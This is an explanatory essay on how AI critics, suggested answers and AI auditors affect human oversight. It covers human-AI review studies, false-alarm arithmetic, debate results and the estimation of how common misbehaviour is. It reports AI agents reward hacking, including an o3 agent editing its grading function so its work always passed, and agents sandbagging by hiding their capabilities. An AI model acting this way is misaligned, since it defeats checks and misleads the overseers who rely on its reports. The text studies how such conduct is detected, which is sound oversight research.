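An assistant helps a reviewer reach a verdict by suggesting answers or doing part of the work. An adversarial critic argues against the answer under review. CriticGPT was between the two, because it helped the reviewer by finding flaws. The distinction matters most when the AI is wrong, because an assistant built on the same model is likely to repeat the mistake and add a plausible reason for it.

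Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this with 416 people, who made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions. The questions included whether a model was lying, whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a factual claim was true. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the verdict.

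| Questions | Share of all questions | People alone | People with suggested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 65.3% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Model wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors because they agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. A second kind of assistant, based on Gemini, divided each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. With this assistant, people's accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though their overall accuracy rose by two points. People with an assistant also approved more of the unsafe plans. They recognized 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans on their own, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two assistants.

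Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons and don't claim that the assistance caused all of the loss. Poorer advice may explain some of it, because on two of the eight question sets the assistants had no web search while the models they were compared with did. Still, the loss is large and appears with both assistants.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, isolated the effect of bad advice by choosing questions the AI got wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants could always decline to answer, but with AI advice available they almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalizing mistakes reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Because the questions were a worst case, the size of the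 effect is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the advice is often right.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, an ideal referee who picked the human verdict whenever only the people were right, and Sonnet's whenever only Sonnet was, would have scored 78.0%, much higher than the people did. The researchers tried 260 ways of choosing between the two verdicts, mostly based on how confident the people and Sonnet were. On average, these did slightly worse than always using whichever was more accurate overall. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, which led to more appropriate trust in an earlier study, or asking people for their own judgment first. Neither suggestion requires a critic, and the experiment didn't include one.

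### False alarms when flaws are rare

Most experiments use a roughly even mix of good and bad work, or at least plenty of both. In real use, flaws may be rare, and a critic that does very well in an experiment can then produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 1% of 10,000 outputs are flawed, a critic that catches 98% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs would flag 98 flawed outputs and 495 correct ones.

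| | Critic objects | Critic doesn't object |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed (100) | 98 | 2 |
| Correct (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 98 of the 593 objections are true, about one in six. If a person needs ten minutes to check each objection, the work takes 99 hours, 82 of them spent on false alarms. For half the objections to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1%. The critic is still very useful here, since checking all 10,000 outputs at the same pace would take almost 1,700 hours. But a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss objections without checking them.

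A critic with these error rates would also provide a strong training signal if the arbiter's verdicts followed its objections, because the difference p − f would be 0.93 no matter how rare the flaws are. False alarms that overwhelm a human reviewer may therefore do little harm in training.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured similar rates on records of AI agents at work. Human reviewers had labeled the misbehavior in these records, which came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass.

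If 100 of 10,000 records contained sandbagging, an auditor like this would flag 80 of them, miss 20, and wrongly flag 495 other records. The sandbagging examples were also partly artificial. Researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning, so real cases might be easier or harder to detect.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet practical where nearly every case must be caught, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The estimate comes from correcting the share of records that the auditor flags:

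share that are bad = (share flagged − f) / (p − f)

In the example where the critic catches 98% of bad records and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, it flags 5.93% of all records, and the formula correctly estimates that 1% are bad. But if the real false-alarm rate is 6% and the developer still believes it is 5%, the formula gives 2.1%, more than double the true rate. When 30% of the records are bad, the same mistake raises the estimate only to 30.8%. The method therefore works well for common misbehavior but is much less reliable for rare misbehavior, unless someone measures the false-alarm rate very precisely on the same sort of records.

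Using several critics catches more flaws but also produces more false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI models and commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. If five critics each independently flag 5% of correct outputs by mistake, about 23% of correct outputs will get at least one false flag. In the example above, that is about 2,240 false alarms, compared with 495 from one critic.

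The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Critics that have to point to something in the text can be expected to miss omissions. RLAC's critic, for instance, had to name a sentence and a wrong claim in it, so it could not flag a fact that was missing from the biography.

AI reviewers can also be biased in favor of the work they review. When METR investigated a hacking incident involving a swarm of AI agents, it spent roughly $400,000 to have AI read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's investigators warned that one of their AI readers would often adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript without questioning it. Such a reader will miss flaws, and its score on a tidy benchmark may not reveal this weakness.

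### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments makes sense if a critic helps by giving the judge information that the judge lacks and can confirm. Debaters do this almost automatically when they quote from a passage hidden from the judge, or explain mirror life or supersonic aircraft to people who have never read about them. Most of the AI judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues had already learned the facts, so the debate gave them little new information, and a skilled argument for the false statement could persuade them to abandon a right answer.

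Whether a judge can confirm an objection depends on the task. A judge can check a counterexample to a program by working through it, if it makes the effort. In sabotaged research, a suspicious line of code may be an ordinary design choice, so even a true objection could be hard to confirm. The people in the debates about technology had only two competing sets of claims and nothing to check them against, but their judgements still improved. That result is closer to the tax reform than any result on code is, but it depends on only 92 people.

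Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both started at about 85% on the same debates, but one got worse and the other got better, so what a judge knows and what it can check don't explain everything. The difference may come from the judges' habits of checking claims, which varied widely in the study by Elasky and colleagues, but Carro and colleagues didn't measure them. Their results also don't show that people are better judges of debate than AI models, because the people started out knowing far less. A fair comparison would need AI judges that really don't know the answer, perhaps because the facts are newer than their training data.

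People who read debates corrected some of their own mistakes, while people who received suggested answers corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. On questions about whether a model was lying, people picked the right answer only 11% of the time when the model listed it, with a supporting argument, below a wrong answer. Nothing on the screen explained what was wrong with the answer they chose. A debater who attacks the wrong answer does explain this, which may be why debate helped. However, the two studies used different questions, and nobody has yet compared suggestions with a critic using the same people and the same AI mistakes.
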